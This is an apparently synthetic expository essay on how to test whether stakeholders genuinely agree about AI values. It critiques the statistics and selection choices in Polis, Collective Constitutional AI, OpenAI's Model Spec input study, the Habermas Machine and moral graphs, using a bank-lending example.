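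Polis also favours popular statements while people are still voting. The chance that it shows someone a statement rises with the square of the estimated share who agree. Other things being equal, a statement with 80% support is four times as likely to appear as one with 40%. Polis gives extra weight to new statements and to those that help place people on the map. Statements that help place people are often divisive, so controversial statements still get votes.

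In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be allowed to operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. After the organisers removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive comments and participants who had cast too few votes, 98 comments and 1,238 participants remained. The software found one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. Both groups thought that drivers should have liability insurance and that fair regulation was important (agreement on endorsement, in the template's terms), but they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated (disagreement on application).

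Small and colleagues, who all belonged to the organisations behind Polis, point out that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this. That is an advantage of Polis, but someone who read only the list of agreed statements would not learn that the groups still disagreed about Uber.

### Opinion groups are not stakeholder groups

Polis groups people by how they vote, not by their role, so a statement can score highly even if a whole stakeholder group rejects it. Suppose 500 applicants and 50 developers vote on many statements about lending. The software finds one group that likes algorithms and one that doesn't, each with 250 applicants and 25 developers. Every applicant but no developer agrees that banks should publish their scoring models. The score depends on how the tester groups the voters:

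| Grouping | Who agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By votes | 250 of 275 in each opinion group | 0.82 |
| By role | 500 of 500 applicants and 0 of 50 developers | 0.02 |

The tester can fix this by recording each participant's role before the voting starts and calculating the shares for each role as well as for each opinion group.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used a modified version of Polis to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. The sample therefore leaves out people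 who pay no attention to AI but may still be affected by it.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing those that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no way of doing so. That is a sensible reason not to train a model on the statement, but removing it makes the process less useful as a test of shared values, because people may well disagree about whether AI should report its users.

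The software found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was using for its own models, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Matching the number made the two constitutions comparable, but it also meant that the length of a company document determined how many ideas counted as public agreement. If Anthropic's constitution had been twice as long, the public one would have included less popular statements. The cut-off was still fairly demanding, because a statement that is equally popular in both groups needs about 85% support in each to score 0.723.

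The two constitutions shared about 50% of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The 50% overlap is hard to interpret. The researchers tagged the concepts themselves, and broader tags would have produced more overlap. Seven of the 21 seed statements also came from Anthropic's constitution, and at least two of these seem to have ended up in the public constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, since there were 275 statements in total. This may be right about the votes, but the seeds could still have influenced what people wrote, because they were included as examples. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Participants also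 had to vote on up to 30 existing statements before they could add their own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring is supposed to prevent this by requiring support in both opinion groups, but it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to form a group on the map. If 5% of participants object to a principle and are spread across both groups, they can hardly affect its score.

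Participants also never had to choose between principles. The constitution includes each principle independently and leaves the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people may agree on a principle but not on how to implement it. Their results are therefore evidence of which principles the US public endorses, but not of how people would rank them, trade them off or apply them.

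### Why the most popular statements mislead

Anyone who publishes only the most popular of many statements will appear to have found a consensus, partly because of luck. Suppose the public is evenly split on each of 200 statements about lending, and 50 randomly chosen people vote on each. The ten most popular statements will average about 65% support by chance. If new people vote on those ten, average support will fall to about 50%.

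Chance can't explain most of the agreement in Collective Constitutional AI, but it probably affected which statements were selected. The 275 statements received about 140 votes each, and one opinion group was nearly twice as large as the other. If the votes were evenly spread, the 90% interval for the score of a statement at the cut-off runs from about 0.63 to 0.81. The median score was 0.70, so many statements could have fallen on either side of the cut-off.

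The second problem remains even with millions of votes. If developers and applicants disagree about 180 of 200 statements, a report that lists only the 20 they agree on overstates how much they share. Vague statements, such as that a chatbot should be friendly, are especially likely to make the list because hardly anyone disagrees with them.

Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting results for all 275 statements. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, which is much better evidence of broad agreement than the constitution. But that figure pools both opinion groups and covers only the statements the moderators kept.

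There are three remedies:

1. *Test the winners again on a fresh sample.* The tester takes the highest-scoring statements to new people from each stakeholder group and applies the thresholds and margins from her template. If she can't afford a new sample, she can select statements using a random half of the participants and measure agreement in the other half. This removes the effect of luck, but not that of the seeds or moderators.
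2. *Report the divisive statements.* She publishes how many statements people proposed, how many the moderators removed and why, and how many passed, along with those that split the groups most. Huang and colleagues give examples of statements that failed, and they published the votes, so others can check the selection.
3. *Vary the seeds and the moderators.* She randomly assigns participants to several separate conversations, each with its own seeds and moderators. If support for explaining rejections comes top in all of them, the organisers' choices are unlikely to be the reason.

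### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to rank answers instead of writing statements. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that applied the company's Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts where the ideal answer may be subjective, and three of the four answers to each prompt were meant to reflect different realistic opinions. This gave participants more room to disagree than a list of appealing principles would have. Participants disagreed with the model mostly about political, sexual or graphic content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

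The 80% figure doesn't show that participants agreed with one another. If it refers to pairs of answers, two people who each match the model on 80% of pairs may match each other on as few as 60%. Two people choosing at random would match on about 50%.

After collecting the rankings and explanations, OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research. A researcher and an AI model separately turned the responses into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals. The process therefore shows that public input can change a company's rules, but not that the public supports the changed rules.

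### The Habermas Machine

A process can also create agreement by changing what people think. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, designed an AI mediator to find common ground and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the "Habermas Machine" after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

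Participants worked in groups, usually of five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. The members ranked those drafts and privately criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

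Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive, not professionals, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with an expert. More importantly, high approval of a group statement is weak evidence that the members shared a view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, attributes the high approval mainly to the simulated election, which selects the statement members are most likely to accept. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if it doesn't fully match their own view.

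The better evidence comes from questions whose wording stayed the same. Participants stated their position on each issue before and after the discussions, and Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens it by 40 points, so the average change equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

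Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their group agreement didn't change, so seeing what others think doesn't alone explain the result. The mediation seems to have produced some agreement that did not exist before.

Views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average but received a weight of 36% in the revised statements, so the shift did not happen because the machine ignored dissent. Tessler and colleagues found no relationship between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved, and concluded that exposure alone to the majority view was not the cause. But their estimate of this relationship was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from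 about −0.08 to 0.20, which leaves the question undecided.

The researchers repeated the process with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Pressure from the majority could explain the shift on prisons, but it is a less obvious explanation for the shift on asylum, because fewer than half of participants supported the change at first. But some people were neutral, so supporters may still have outnumbered opponents in many groups.

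None of this work compared stakeholder groups, and the questions were about British politics rather than AI. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that their method loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, which could matter if bank engineers and rejected applicants have never met.

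### Moral graphs

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a different method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). In a talk on the paper, Klingefjord (2024) pointed out that two people may understand "freedom" entirely differently, and that an AI can't tell from the word when or how to apply it. Participants therefore describe on "values cards" what they think matters in a particular situation, rather than voting on such words. They then judge whether one card is wiser than another for that situation. These judgments form a *moral graph*, a network that links each value to the ones people consider wiser.

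*New paper on aligning AI with human values* describes testing this process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the first trial, which OpenAI funded, claims that the process had "bridging effects".

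The 89% figure measures agreement about a procedure, not about abortion. People who lose an election can also think it was fair. To find out whether the process brings opposing views closer, the tester can look at the people who started with the value that others judged less wise. If 80% of them agree that the other value is wiser, views have converged, but if only the people who already held that value say so, they have outvoted the rest.

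The process often ranked "expert" values highest, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had defined who the experts were. Participants may have come to share these values, or they may have deferred to people with more experience. Similarly, in lending, developers might accept a rejected applicant's view of what a useful explanation contains without caring about explanations as much as she does.

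### Who took part

None of these AI projects compared developers, users, regulators and affected publics. Collective Constitutional AI and the moral graph trial sampled US adults, and OpenAI recruited people from 19 countries. Company staff chose seed statements or prompts, moderated statements or reviewed proposals, but didn't answer the questions as a separate group.

Citizens' assemblies on AI, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, usually have the same limitation. Belgium held one in 2024 with 60 members of the public. Meta and Stanford University have organised discussions of AI among members of the public in several countries, and the Collective Intelligence Project runs regular Global Dialogues with people around the world. The workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany that Hohendanner and colleagues reported were also for laypeople.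 Officials and company experts may brief the participants or receive their recommendations, but that doesn't show whether the officials and experts agree with the participants. The Uber discussion in Taiwan comes closer to comparing groups with different stakes, because its organisers invited people with opposing roles, but the published results are broken down by opinion group rather than by role.

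Some recent work doesn't look for consensus. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers who use language models to record responses that didn't fit the situation, then discussed with them which values were at risk. The participants mentioned both personal values and ones specific to their work, such as sustainability and research integrity. A dozen academics can't show what users in general want, but such workshops are a good source of survey items because participants don't have to agree on wording.

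### Whether agreement after deliberation is worth more

Agreement that people reach by deliberating may be worth more than agreement between first reactions. Many loan applicants have never considered how a lower approval threshold affects defaults, and many developers have never heard a rejected applicant describe the consequences. If they agree after learning these things, their agreement is less likely to disappear when somebody explains the issue.

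Deliberation can also help people agree on what they are disagreeing about. Suppose a bank can leave its threshold alone, lower it slightly for a protected group, or lower it a lot. Someone who wants to leave it alone would normally prefer a slight reduction to a large one. If everybody's support falls steadily as the options get further from their favourite, their preferences are *single-peaked*, and majority voting can't produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. List and colleagues (2013) studied deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens receive balanced information and discuss it. They found that preferences were closer to single-peaked afterwards, especially on less prominent issues. The participants could still want different things, so the convergence test would miss this progress. The tester can detect it by asking people to rank all the options before and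 after the discussion.

People may agree because of social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length. When the others in the room, who were secretly working with Asch, all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when they could write their answers privately. Participants in the Habermas Machine also write privately, which is an advantage over an open discussion, where an applicant may not want to contradict an engineer who built the system. Tessler and colleagues note that in research on citizens' assemblies, opinions sometimes became more alike and sometimes more polarised.

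The agreement may also fade. Tessler and colleagues asked for people's positions immediately after the discussions, so their results can't show whether the changes lasted. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that televised campaign advertisements in Texas strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effects quickly wore off. Deliberation takes more thought than watching an advertisement, so its effects may last longer. More than 500 US voters deliberated at America in One Room in 2019, and a year later they voted differently from a control group. But that doesn't show that people whose views had moved closer together still held similar views.

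To separate these effects, the tester can randomly assign developers and applicants to discuss lending in mixed groups, to read the same information alone, or to do neither. She asks everyone privately whether the bank should make its algorithm fairer at a cost of five points of accuracy, before the exercise, straight afterwards and six months later. Suppose the gaps between developers and applicants, in percentage points, are:

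| Condition | Before | Straight afterwards | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed discussion | 30 | 10 | 23 |
| Information only | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Assuming the samples are large enough to rule out chance, discussion narrowed the gap by 12 points more than information alone, but this extra agreement had disappeared six months later. The information had a smaller effect that mostly lasted. The bank could truthfully say that informed developers and applicants are somewhat closer to each other than uninformed ones, but it would have greatly overstated the lasting agreement if it had issued a press release on the day of the discussion.
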